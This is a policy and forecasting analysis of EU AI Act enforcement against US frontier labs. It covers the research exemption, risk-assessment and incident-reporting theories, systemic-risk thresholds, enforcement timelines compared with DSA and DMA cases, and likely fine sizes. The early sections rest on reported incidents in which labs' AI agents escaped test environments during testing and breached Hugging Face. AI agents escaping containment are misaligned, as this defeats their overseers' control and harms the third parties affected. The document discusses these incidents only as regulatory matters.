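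An unnamed Commission official took the opposing view, telling Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach also affected customers in the EU.

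The comparison is a good reason to want a law that covers escapes, but it doesn't show that the AI Act covers them. The exemption depends on whether the provider has placed the model on the market, not on where a test has its effects. Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which an escape is not. The Commission could argue that an agent loose on the internet is in real world conditions, but on the wording alone, Scannell's reading is more natural.

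The official's argument would also be stronger against OpenAI than against Anthropic. The effect of the Hugging Face breach on EU customers is already public, but the Commission still had to ask whether the other incidents had affected the EU.

The facts could make much of this dispute unnecessary, because the exemption covers only what happens before a model reaches the market. If the agents ran on a model that EU customers could already use, the lab could not rely on the exemption for that model. It is also unclear where one model ends and the next begins. The Commission's guidelines treat all of a provider's work on a model after its main pretraining run as part of the same model's life cycle, so an unreleased test version might count as the same model as an earlier version already on sale. A lab could ask the Court of Justice to reject that reading.

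### Failed risk assessment by a provider already on the market

Article 55 already bound OpenAI and Anthropic because both had systemic-risk models on the EU market before the summer. This gives the Commission a better argument than treating an escape as a release. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption for such research.

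On this theory, the breach of Hugging Face would be evidence of an infringement rather than the infringement itself. The AI Office would ask whether the lab had foreseen that its agents might leave the test environment, whether its precautions matched that risk, and what it did afterwards. The autumn requests included a question about changes to risk assessment and security, which fits this approach well.

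The text of the Act also suggests that the law applies before a model's release, because the risks that Article 55 covers include those that stem from development. The Commission also holds that purely internal use of a systemic-risk model is not exempt. Because both labs signed the Code, the AI Office can assess them against commitments they chose to make.

The labs' best reply is that Article 2(8) exempts testing before release from the whole regulation, including Article 55. They could read "development" in Article 55 more narrowly, as covering risks that arise while a company builds a model but reach the EU only once the model is on the market. They could add that the Act's duties apply to particular models, so a failure with an unreleased model proves nothing about the released ones.

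Even under the narrow reading, the Commission would have some grounds to act. If a lab's agents escape during testing and the lab later releases the same model in the EU, its risk assessment for the release should address the escape. Omitting it would be a failure concerning a model on the market. The Commission's position is therefore strongest for models that labs later released and weakest for research models that were never released.

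A lab's lawyers would also argue that the Commission cannot fine a company for conduct that predates its power to fine. The breach of Hugging Face ended in July, before that power began on 2 August. It also fell within the adjustment year, when the AI Office had promised to assume that signatories of the Code were acting in good faith. The Commission could answer that poor risk assessment is a continuing infringement that lasted beyond 2 August, or build its case on what the lab did after that date. It would need evidence of conditions inside the lab from August onward, which the replies to its requests may provide.

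### A narrower case about incident reports

The Commission could instead argue that a lab reported an incident too late or left out something important. The Act requires only that labs report incidents "without undue delay", but signatories to the Code of Practice commit to sending a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days of learning that the model was involved.

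The Graz incident shows how such a case might start. Cornelißen cites a report in The Next Web that OpenAI's leadership knew about the incident weeks before the company publicly confirmed it on 5 September. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that it had an incident report, but Regnier refused to say when it had arrived. OpenAI may have waited weeks if it filed the report only when the story became public, but there is no case about lateness if it filed soon after its leaders found out. Regnier also said that incident reports must be precise about the measures a company intends to take. He may have been hinting that OpenAI's report was too vague, or only giving general advice.

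A reporting case has practical advantages for a new regulator. It depends largely on dates and documents, so the AI Office would not have to decide how secure a test environment ought to be, which the law says little about. A late report in August or September would also fall within the period in which the Commission can impose fines. The autumn requests asked for all breaches of containment, so the AI Office can compare each lab's answers with the reports that lab had already filed.

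But a reporting case has two weaknesses. First, the Act limits serious incidents to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Messages on a wiki hardly fit any of these. The breach of Hugging Face is a better candidate, especially under the Code, which expressly mentions cyberattacks. Second, it is harder to argue that OpenAI reported that breach late without knowing when it told the AI Office, and OpenAI had disclosed the breach publicly by July.

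The other weakness is, again, the research exemption. If the Act does not apply to testing before release, a lab can argue that it had no duty to report what happened in a test. OpenAI did report the Graz incident, which makes this argument more awkward for it to make but doesn't defeat it, since companies often report to regulators out of caution.

A reporting case would probably be quicker to prove than a case about risk assessment, but it would matter less. A fine for one late report would likely be below 1% of turnover, and the remedy would be better reporting, which doesn't change a model. A finding of failed risk assessment would concern the lab's central safety duties and could lead to new safeguards or a delayed release. The Commission can open proceedings on both grounds and drop the weaker one before it sends preliminary findings.

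### How likely the Commission is to open proceedings

The legal dispute lowers the chance of a fine much more than the chance that the Commission opens proceedings. The Commission can open proceedings on a suspicion worth investigating and settle the scope of the exemption later. It may even want a case to establish its reading of the law.

Bloomberg's report is the strongest reason to expect a case soon. The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, supports that timetable. The Commission sent X its first DSA request for information on 12 October 2023 and opened proceedings 67 days later. With Meta, it took just over six months. If the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic went out around mid-October 2026, similar gaps would mean proceedings opening between mid-December and late April. These two examples make proceedings seem more likely than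 they are, because the Commission has also sent many DSA requests that never led to any. But it rarely prepares a case, as Bloomberg says it is doing here, without some intention of opening it.

The forecast also doesn't depend on one incident or one company. The Commission could open a case against OpenAI, Anthropic or any other US frontier lab over safety, copyright or transparency. More incidents are likely as labs test more capable agents, and the deadline leaves two years for them to happen.

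The expected cases may not appear. The AI Office may be satisfied with the replies, or it may prefer a structured dialogue, particularly with two companies that signed the Code and are already cooperating. Senior officials may hold a case back to avoid a quarrel with Washington, or the AI Office may lack the staff to run it. Press reports also often predict Commission action too early. In April 2025 the New York Times reported that penalties against X under the DSA would come that summer, but the Commission announced its fine in December.

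The ranges below are the author's estimates as of early December 2026. They cover only formal proceedings under the general-purpose AI rules, so another request for information would not count.

| Deadline | Chance that the Commission opens formal proceedings against at least one US frontier lab |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2027 | 70–85% |
| Early deadline (before 1 January 2028) | 80–90% |
| Late deadline (31 December 2028) | 88–95% |

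The estimate for mid-2027 assumes a roughly even chance of an opening by the end of January. If there is none by then, the estimate for the end of June should fall from 78%, the middle of the range, to about 56%. This is because 28 of the 78 points fall between February and June, and 28 is 56% of the 50 points that remain if nothing has happened by the end of January. A public statement that the replies had satisfied the AI Office should lower the estimate much further, while a newly disclosed escape that affected organisations in the EU should raise it.

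## Whether systemic-risk classification counts as a constraint

A safety case against OpenAI or Anthropic would probably rest on Article 55, which binds only providers of models with systemic risk. The most capable US models are classified this way almost automatically, so classification matters to the forecast only if the duties that come with it make a lab delay or change a model.

### How a model enters the class

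Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, measured with suitable technical tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed to meet the first condition if its training used more than 10^25 operations. According to Recital 111, that total includes pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

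The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure:

1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that its model will meet it.
2. The provider may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
3. The Commission assesses the argument. If it rejects it, the model stays in the class.
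4. The Commission can designate a model that the provider failed to notify, or one below the threshold that seems just as capable or influential. It can do so on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel.
5. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new reasons.
6. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk and keeps it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

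The right to object is unlikely to help a frontier lab. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the objection must concern the model's capabilities. A lab would have to persuade the Commission that its model is much weaker than its training suggests, while telling customers that the same model is highly capable.

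Notification comes early because, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains, training a large model takes a lot of planning and the developer allocates the computing power in advance. A lab therefore usually knows before training begins that a model will cross the threshold. The notification must include the estimated computation and the method of calculating it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

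A lab might dispute this timing by arguing, as it could in the incident cases, that the Act does not cover a model still in development, so there is nothing to notify yet. However, the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says that providers must notify when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

The threshold can also change. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission's research arm published six reports on the rules for general-purpose models in October 2025, and MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) lists the training threshold among their subjects. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026.

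### Which side of the threshold the 2026 models are on

Labs rarely say how much computation they use, but Anthropic's chief science officer did so on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Radar Digital's account of the post, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set performance records.

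A model under 10^26 can be above or below the EU threshold, which is 10^25.

The usual approximation for training computation is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are fragments of text. The 6 is there because, for each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when training works out how to correct it. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula.

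Anthropic does not publish these numbers. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that the Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters and that Anthropic used about 60 tokens per parameter. That makes 27 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25

The result is about seven times the EU threshold and still below 10^26. At a steady pace, the run would have crossed the threshold about 14% of the way through training. Kaplan's statement would also be true of a model with 150 billion active parameters and the same ratio of tokens to parameters, which would need only 8.1 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold.

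Nesov had earlier guessed 3 × 10^26 for the same models and lowered the figure after Kaplan's post, so the calculation illustrates the post but does not confirm it. The approximation also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model learns from graded attempts. Even so, the estimate would have to be seven times too high for an Opus model to fall below the threshold.

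Larger models are further above the threshold. Nesov supposes 3 × 10^26 operations for Anthropic's Fable 5.0. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associated leading frontier models with roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Neither figure comes from a lab's own records, but both would have to be too high by a factor of 30 or more for these models to fall below the threshold. Every US frontier lab very probably has at least one model over it, although some smaller, cheaper models may be under it.

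More efficient training could eventually bring a frontier model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but the European Commission could still designate it as a systemic-risk model. The criteria listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* include the number of parameters and the size or quality of the data. The Commission has also said that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive, and most current frontier models have both.

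It would make more difference if the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, because most of the Claude models released in 2026 would then lose the presumption. They could still be classified as systemic-risk models because of their capabilities, but the dispute would then be about benchmarks, which are easier to contest than a count of operations.

### Who has notified

No official list of systemic-risk models appears to be public as of early December 2026. No US lab is publicly known to have notified a model or to have contested its classification.

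There is good indirect evidence that labs have notified the Commission. The Commission says it has received information from providers of the most advanced models since 2025, and it cites notification as an example of their obligations. Six US labs have signed the Code's safety chapter, which is useful only to companies with a systemic-risk model. By August, the AI Office also knew enough to ask some companies extra questions about Article 55, as Mätzler reports. The Future of Life Institute considers it highly plausible that the Commission can fine a lab for not notifying, and a lab would gain little by risking a fine to avoid a short filing.

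Meta is the least certain case because it has signed no part of the Code. Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral as makers of models that the new rules would cover, but it was referring to foundation models in general as well as those with systemic risk. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, an outside assessment, treats OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol as models with systemic risk, which is a reasonable inference but not evidence of what OpenAI filed.

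The number of notifications would not be very informative, because the Commission takes such a broad view of a model's life cycle that a single filing could cover several products.

### Is notification itself a constraint?

Systemic-risk classification is arguably a constraint because a lab has to tell a foreign regulator about a model that may be months from release and that its competitors know nothing about. The lab can also expect more questions from the AI Office than other companies receive. Large labs do seem to dislike disclosure. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes an official as saying that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, even in the training-data summary that the law requires.

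Notifying the Commission doesn't delay or alter a model. The lab doesn't need the Commission's approval and can continue training on the day it files. An estimate of training computation with a note on the method is paperwork, so it does not pass the development test on its own.

Notification also does not create the safety duties. A model above the threshold is in the class whether or not its provider has notified the Commission, unless the Commission accepts an objection. Counting notifications as constraints would mean that the rules had constrained nearly every US frontier lab since August 2025, when the duty to notify began, and the answer to the forecast would be yes before the Commission had taken any action.

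The threshold could also constrain a lab if the lab trained a model less to stay below it. This is plausible for a small model near 10^25 operations, but a lab would have to cut the training of a model like Opus by about six-sevenths, and would then have a much worse product to sell worldwide.

### What the duties add to existing practice

Before Article 55 took effect, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published safety frameworks that dealt with much of what it requires. Each framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the lab tests for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them.

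Some voluntary plans give outsiders more access to a company than a regulator's questionnaire does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces that the company will embed evaluators from several outside organisations to verify safety practices and report incidents, and will give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

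American state law partly overlaps with the EU rules. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), compares SB 53 with a newer Illinois act that expressly covers model development. According to the article, the main disclosure duties in these laws still begin when a company deploys a model, and the states regulate earlier work indirectly, through risk assessments of internal use and yearly third-party audits.

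California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so Kaplan's figure implies that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below its threshold. For a model between 10^25 and 10^26, the EU's duties may be the only binding rules of this kind, which would make them more important in law than a comparison of the two texts suggests. The practical difference is smaller, because Anthropic's own framework also covers models below California's threshold.

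The EU duties could matter most when a lab wants to relax its own policy, for example because a competitor is about to release a better model. The lab can rewrite a voluntary framework in a week, but Article 55 would still apply, and the Commission can ask why the lab now accepts a risk it considered unacceptable a few months earlier.

How much Article 55 would constrain a lab depends on who decides what is acceptable. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that providers' own criteria still partly define compliance. The labs take their own positions on what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. A lab is unlikely to fail a standard it sets itself. This could change once the AI Office rejects a lab's risk assessment, but there is no public sign that it has done so.

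No frontier model released so far is publicly known to have been delayed, or to have different safeguards, because of these duties. The closest cases have other explanations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes one model released in two forms in September 2026. Fable 5.1 is generally available, while Mythos 5.1 has different safeguards, designed to support cybersecurity and life sciences work, and is open only to customers in trusted access programmes. Access depends on the type of customer, not the customer's location, and Anthropic isn't known to have attributed the difference to the AI Act. OpenAI's statement about how its safety work follows the Code is also weak evidence of a constraint, because it describes practices that the company may have adopted anyway.

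Labs may also make changes that the public doesn't see. The Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and has held them with providers since 2025. If an AI Office official persuades a lab to strengthen a filter before release, neither side has much reason to announce it.

### Estimates for notification and its effects

The ranges below are the author's estimates as of early December 2026. The first row gives the chance that at least one US frontier lab will have notified a model, whether or not the public learns of it.

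| Event | Early deadline (before 1 January 2028) | Late deadline (31 December 2028) |
|---|---|---|
| A US frontier lab notifies the Commission of a systemic-risk model | 98–99% | 98–99% |
| The systemic-risk duties lead to a material constraint without a Commission order, a binding commitment or an EU-only delay | 3–8% | 6–12% |

The first event has almost certainly happened already, so the later deadline does not make it more likely. If the question required public confirmation, the answer would be much less certain, because the Commission has been slow to publish its list.

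The ranges in the table's second row come from multiplying two judged probabilities. The chance that the duties change a frontier model's release or safeguards enough to pass the development test is perhaps 15–25% by the early deadline and 25–35% by the late one. If that happens, the chance that a company or the Commission says so on the record, with evidence that the lab would otherwise have acted differently, is about 20–30% by the early deadline and 25–35% by the late one. No case is known since August 2025, which supports a low figure, but only weakly, because the Commission could not fine anyone for the first year.

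Much of the uncertainty is therefore about what will become public. If a lab stated in a release note that it had planned to launch without a safeguard but added it to meet Article 55, that could settle the question. It would not count under the stricter definition, which requires a binding decision by the Commission.

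## How soon a fine could come and how large it could be

A fine is easier to verify than a change to a lab's safeguards, because the Commission announces it and a judge needs only the amount and the lab's turnover. But each of the seven fines the Commission has imposed under the two EU laws most like this one came at least 13 months after it opened the case. A case opened in mid-January 2027 would leave less than 12 months until the early deadline and about 23 and a half months until the late one.

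### From opening to decision

The European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 sets out how a case under Article 101 proceeds:

1. Opening. The Commission decides to open proceedings. It can use its other powers first, so much of the evidence may already be in hand.
2. Preliminary findings. The Commission tells the provider which breaches it suspects.
3. Access to the file. The provider receives the documents that the findings cite, without other companies' business secrets. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read nearly all the rest, but can't share it with their client.
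4. Reply. The provider has at least 21 days and 50 pages, plus annexes, and can ask for more time.
5. Decision. The Commission fines the provider or closes the case. It can reopen a closed case, for example if the provider misled it or the model's systemic risks have changed significantly.
6. Court review. The provider can challenge the fine before the EU courts.

The regulation sets no deadline for a decision. The only time limit is the limitation period of five to ten years, which pauses while a decision is before the Court.

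On paper, a simple case could therefore end within a few months. The DMA requires the Commission to consult a committee of member states before it imposes a fine, as it did before fining Google in July 2026, but Article 101 of the AI Act only requires it to inform the AI Board about fines "as appropriate".

In practice, most of the time before a fine is spent gathering and disputing evidence. The European Commission's Google Search decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), gives an example in its opening pages. The Commission opened the case in March 2024 and sent four requests for information between May and August. Google's parent company, Alphabet, answered the May request in five instalments, the last in mid-August, and finished answering the fourth request on 9 September. The Commission issued preliminary findings six months later and imposed the fine 16 months after that.

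### Every case under the DSA and the DMA

The DSA regulates online platforms and search engines, and the DMA regulates how the largest technology companies, known as gatekeepers, treat their users and rivals. The Commission enforces both laws itself, largely against American companies. The DSA is the better comparison for a case against a lab over safety because, like the AI Act, it requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks.

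The table covers every proceeding under either law that could have ended in a fine. The DSA dates come mainly from the European Commission's public record of its supervision of large platforms. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), the Commission opened the first five DMA cases, against Alphabet, Apple and Meta, on 25 March 2024. The European Commission's *Commission opens non-compliance investigations against Alphabet, Apple and Meta* lists the suspected practices. Most of the later DMA history is in the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026).

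| Company and subject | Law | Opened | First preliminary findings | Outcome | Months | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | DSA | Dec 2023 | Jul 2024 | Fine, Dec 2025 | 23.6 | €120 million |
| TikTok | DSA | Feb 2024 | May 2025 | Partly settled, rest open | 33+ | – |
| AliExpress | DSA | Mar 2024 | Jun 2025 | Partly settled, then fine, Jul 2026 | 28.2 | €550 million |
| Apple, links to offers outside the App Store | DMA | Mar 2024 | Jun 2024 | Fine, Apr 2025 | 13.0 | €500 million |
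| Meta, "consent or pay" advertising | DMA | Mar 2024 | Jul 2024 | Fine, Apr 2025 | 13.0 | €200 million |
| Apple, browser choice | DMA | Mar 2024 | None | Closed, Apr 2025 | 13.0 | None |
| Google, ranking of its own services | DMA | Mar 2024 | Mar 2025 | Fine, Jul 2026 | 27.9 | €460 million |
| Google, links to offers outside Google Play | DMA | Mar 2024 | Mar 2025 | Fine, Jul 2026 | 27.9 | €430 million |
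| TikTok Lite | DSA | Apr 2024 | None | Settled, Aug 2024 | 3.5 | None |
| Meta, advertising and illegal content | DSA | Apr 2024 | Oct 2025 | Partly settled, rest open | 31+ | – |
| Meta, protection of minors | DSA | May 2024 | Unclear | Open | 30+ | – |
| Apple, terms for rival app stores | DMA | Jun 2024 | Apr 2025 | Open in Mar 2026 | 21+ | – |
| Temu | DSA | Oct 2024 | Jul 2025 | Fine, May 2026 | 18.9 | €200 million |
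| TikTok, elections | DSA | Dec 2024 | Unclear | Open | 23+ | – |
| Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos (four cases) | DSA | May 2025 | Mar 2026 (none listed for XVideos) | Open | 18+ | – |
| Google, demotion of publishers' pages | DMA | Nov 2025 | None known | Open in Mar 2026 | 4+ | – |
| X, Grok and recommendations | DSA | Jan 2026 | None | Open | 10+ | – |
| Shein | DSA | Feb 2026 | None | Open | 9+ | – |
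| Snapchat | DSA | Mar 2026 | None | Open | 8+ | – |
| Booking.com | DSA | Oct 2026 | None | Open | 1+ | – |

A plus sign marks a case with no final outcome. Months for these cases are counted to early December 2026, or to March 2026 for the two DMA cases whose later status is uncertain. Two entries for preliminary findings are unclear because the Commission's record lists findings by company, and Meta and TikTok each have more than one case. The table leaves out specification proceedings under the DMA, in which the Commission tells a company how to comply, because they are not aimed at fines.

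The Commission can keep pursuing a company after settling part of a case or fining it. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* records that it made promises by Meta binding on 30 November 2026. Three days later it issued new preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, in proceedings it had opened in April 2024. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* concerns further suspected breaches by Temu, which the Commission had already fined.

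### The share of cases fined within one and two years

Seven of the 23 cases in the table, or 30%, led to a fine. That figure is too low as an estimate of how often cases end in a fine, because it counts every open case as ending without one. Counting only the nine finished cases gives 78%, which is too high because the open cases include some of the slowest.

The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when a trial ends before all the patients have had an outcome, avoids both errors. It counts an open case only for the time it has been observed. For each fine the Commission imposed, the method calculates the share of cases still in the count that were not fined at that point, then multiplies these shares together. In the version below, settled and closed cases stay in the count throughout because they ended without a fine.

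| Months since opening | Cases in the count | Fines at that point | Share that escaped | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 18 | 2 (Apple, Meta) | 16/18 | 89% |
| 19 | 12 | 1 (Temu) | 11/12 | 81% |
| 24 | 10 | 1 (X) | 9/10 | 73% |
| 28 | 8 | 3 (Google twice, AliExpress) | 5/8 | 46% |

The count starts at 18 because five of the 23 cases have less than 13 months of known history. It falls to 12 at 19 months because Apple and Meta had been fined by then and the four pornography cases are only 18 months old.

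The Commission fined no one within 12 months, and the estimated share fined within 24 months is 27%. That share doubles to 54% over the next few months. The choice of law makes little difference to the 24-month estimate, which is 25% for DSA cases alone and 33% for DMA cases alone.

A fine within a year is still possible, even though none of the 18 cases produced one that quickly. A common correction for small samples adds one imaginary case with such a fine and one without, which gives a probability of 1/20, or 5%. The sample is also effectively smaller than 18, because the Commission fined Apple and Meta on the same day, and both Google fines also shared a date. Those four cases provide roughly two independent pieces of evidence about timing.

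### A case that opens in January 2027

The fastest fines, on Apple and Meta under the DMA, came 394 days after the cases opened. At that speed, a case against a lab had to open by 2 December 2026 to produce a fine before 2028. The Commission had announced none by then, so it would have to move faster than it did against Apple and Meta to fine a lab in time.

A fine could come by the late deadline, the end of 2028, but that depends on exactly when the case opens. At Temu's pace of 574 days, a case could open as late as 6 June 2027 and still produce a fine in time. At X's pace of 718 days, it would have to open by 13 January 2027. If the Commission opens a case later in January, a fine at X's pace would just miss the deadline, and the starting estimate would drop from 27% to 19%. At the pace of the Google and AliExpress cases, the fine would come in 2029.

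The time between preliminary findings and a fine varies less than the length of the whole case. It was about 10 months for Apple, Meta and Temu, 13 for AliExpress, and 16 to 17 for Google and X. At the 10-month pace, a fine in 2027 would require preliminary findings by about the end of February 2027, only weeks after the case is expected to open. A fine by the end of 2028 would require them by about the end of February 2028. If none have been issued by then, a fine in time becomes much less likely.

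### Why a first safety case may be slower

The evidence that first cases under a new law are slow is mixed. The first DMA cases include the fastest fines in the table, but they concerned fairly specific prohibitions. The first DSA case, against X, took almost two years to produce a fine. The Commission fined X only for its paid blue checkmarks, its advertising library and its refusal to give researchers data, and left the harder questions about illegal content open.

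A case under Article 55 would resemble the harder part of the X investigation. The AI Office would have to decide, with no earlier decision to follow, whether a lab's risk assessment was good enough. It would also have to answer the lab's argument that the Act exempts testing before release. Similar DSA cases have been slow. The Commission took 28 months to reach its decision on AliExpress, a Chinese marketplace. It fined the company for failing to stop the sale of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products (Stan, 2026, *AliExpress fine*).

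The Meta scam case is an even closer parallel. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission criticises both Meta's assessment of the risk from scam advertisements and its measures against them. The Commission had Meta's first four annual risk assessments to work from, but still needed 31 months to reach preliminary findings on this point.

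Even a case with strong facts can take a long time. The Commission opened its investigation into Grok, xAI's chatbot, in January 2026, after X users had used it to make sexualised images of real people, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, considers such images an area where the content is least in doubt as illegal, and notes that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. The investigation was still open in early December.

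On the other hand, the Commission now fines companies more often than it used to. It had imposed no DSA sanctions by late November 2025, when DSA Observatory's *Waiting for the DSA’s Big Enforcement Moment* (2025) cited the law's complexity and geopolitics as reasons. The Commission fined X nine days later, and fines on Temu and AliExpress followed within eight months. In July it fined Google despite US threats of retaliation, according to McNeil's *EU strikes Google with $1 billion fine in major crackdown* (2026). Estimates based on the whole period since 2023 may therefore be a little low for 2027 and 2028.

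The Commission may also open two cases, one against OpenAI and one against Anthropic. That would give it two chances to impose a fine, but the outcomes would be linked because both labs would claim the research exemption and the same small office would handle both cases.

These points lower the chance of a fine by the late deadline in a single case that opens in January from the record's 19–27% to perhaps 10–17%. The chance of a fine in at least one of two such cases is about 15–25%.

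### Fines for bad answers

The Commission might fine a lab sooner for a bad answer to a request for information. Article 101 allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers if the lab acted intentionally or negligently. To prove this, the AI Office would compare what the lab wrote with what the lab knew. The research exemption would also be harder to rely on, because the lab must answer accurately whether or not the incident itself broke the law. The autumn requests to OpenAI and Anthropic could lead to such a case.

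An EU merger case gives some idea of how quickly a fine could come and how large it could be. In December 2016 the Commission formally accused Facebook of giving misleading information during its purchase of WhatsApp, and in May 2017 it fined the company €110 million. That five-month gap was half the shortest one in the DSA and DMA cases. The fine was about 0.4% of Facebook's turnover in the previous year, so an equivalent fine on a lab would not meet the 1% test. But merger law caps such fines at 1% of turnover, while the AI Act allows up to 3% for giving incorrect or misleading information, the same maximum as for breaching the safety duties.

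A fine of this kind is still unlikely. The Commission has sent dozens of requests under the DSA since 2023 and has not fined anyone for a bad answer. Before fining a lab, it would have to issue preliminary findings and wait for the lab's reply, as in any other case. Large companies have experienced lawyers who check their answers, and a lab that discovers an omission can correct it. The chance of such a fine on any US frontier lab is about 0.5–2% by the early deadline and 1–4% by the late one.

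### The legal maximum for each lab

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide turnover for every US frontier lab. The alternative cap of €15 million applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million, and all the labs are well above that level.

| Company | Turnover used | 1% test | 3% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $13 billion (2025) | $130 million | $390 million |
| Anthropic | $32.6 billion (2026, illustrative) | $326 million | $978 million |
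| Alphabet | About $400 billion (2025) | $4 billion | $12 billion |

The Anthropic figure is twice the company's revenue for the first half of 2026. The total for 2026 will probably be higher, because the figure doesn't include any growth in the second half. The OpenAI and Alphabet figures are rounded revenue for 2025, and OpenAI's comes from press reports because the company was private.

These amounts will be out of date by the time of any fine, because a decision in 2027 would use 2026 turnover and a decision in 2028 would use 2027 turnover. If Anthropic's turnover doubled again in 2027, to about $65 billion, a fine in 2028 would have to reach $650 million to pass the 1% test. Delay makes a fine on a fast-growing lab more likely, but it also makes the test harder to pass.

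The relevant turnover may be that of the provider's whole corporate group. Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover without specifying whether that includes parent companies. Under the DMA, the Commission addressed its Google Search decision to Alphabet and every entity it controls, and it would probably try to do the same under the AI Act. Including parent companies would matter most for xAI, whose model business is a small part of a group that also has a rocket launch business.

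### Past fines as shares of turnover

Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026) lists the DMA fines on Google, Apple and Meta alongside the much larger 2018 fine on Google over Android. The Android case fell under competition law, which, like the DMA, allows fines of up to 10% of turnover. The DSA allows up to 6%.

| Fine | Amount | Approximate turnover of the company or its group | Share of turnover | Share of the legal maximum |
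|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, DMA | €200 million | €150 billion | 0.13% | 1% |
| Apple, DMA | €500 million | €360 billion | 0.14% | 1% |
| Google, DMA (two fines) | €890 million | €355 billion | 0.25% | 3% |
| Temu, DSA | €200 million | €50 billion | 0.4% | 7% |
| AliExpress, DSA | €550 million | €125 billion | 0.4% | 7% |
| X, DSA | €120 million | €2.5 billion | About 5% | About 80% |
| Google Android, competition law | €4.34 billion | €98 billion | 4.4% | 44% |

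The turnover figures are rounded group revenue from around the year before each fine, converted to euros. For Temu and AliExpress, they are the parent companies' revenue. X publishes no accounts, so its figure is a rough outside estimate for the platform alone. X's fine would be a much smaller share of turnover if the Commission had counted other companies that Elon Musk controls.

Every DSA and DMA fine except X's is below 0.5% of turnover. If the Commission again set fines at 1–7% of the legal maximum, as it did for Meta, Apple, Google, Temu and AliExpress, a fine under the AI Act would be 0.03–0.2% of turnover.

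But the Commission may set fines partly by their size in euros rather than as a percentage of turnover, as the X case suggests. The seven DSA and DMA fines range from €120 million to €550 million, even though the companies' revenues differ by a factor of more than a hundred. At the exchange rate Xinhua used, about $1.14 to the euro, 1% of Anthropic's illustrative 2026 turnover is €286 million, and four of the seven fines were larger than that. If Anthropic's turnover doubled in 2027, the 1% threshold would be about €570 million, which is more than any of the seven fines.

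A first fine would probably also be modest under the legal criteria. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The duties for general-purpose models have applied only since August 2025, so no breach can have started earlier. In the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), repeated breaches were another factor in the calculation, but a first offender would have no earlier breaches of the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic can also point to their commitments under the Code of Practice.

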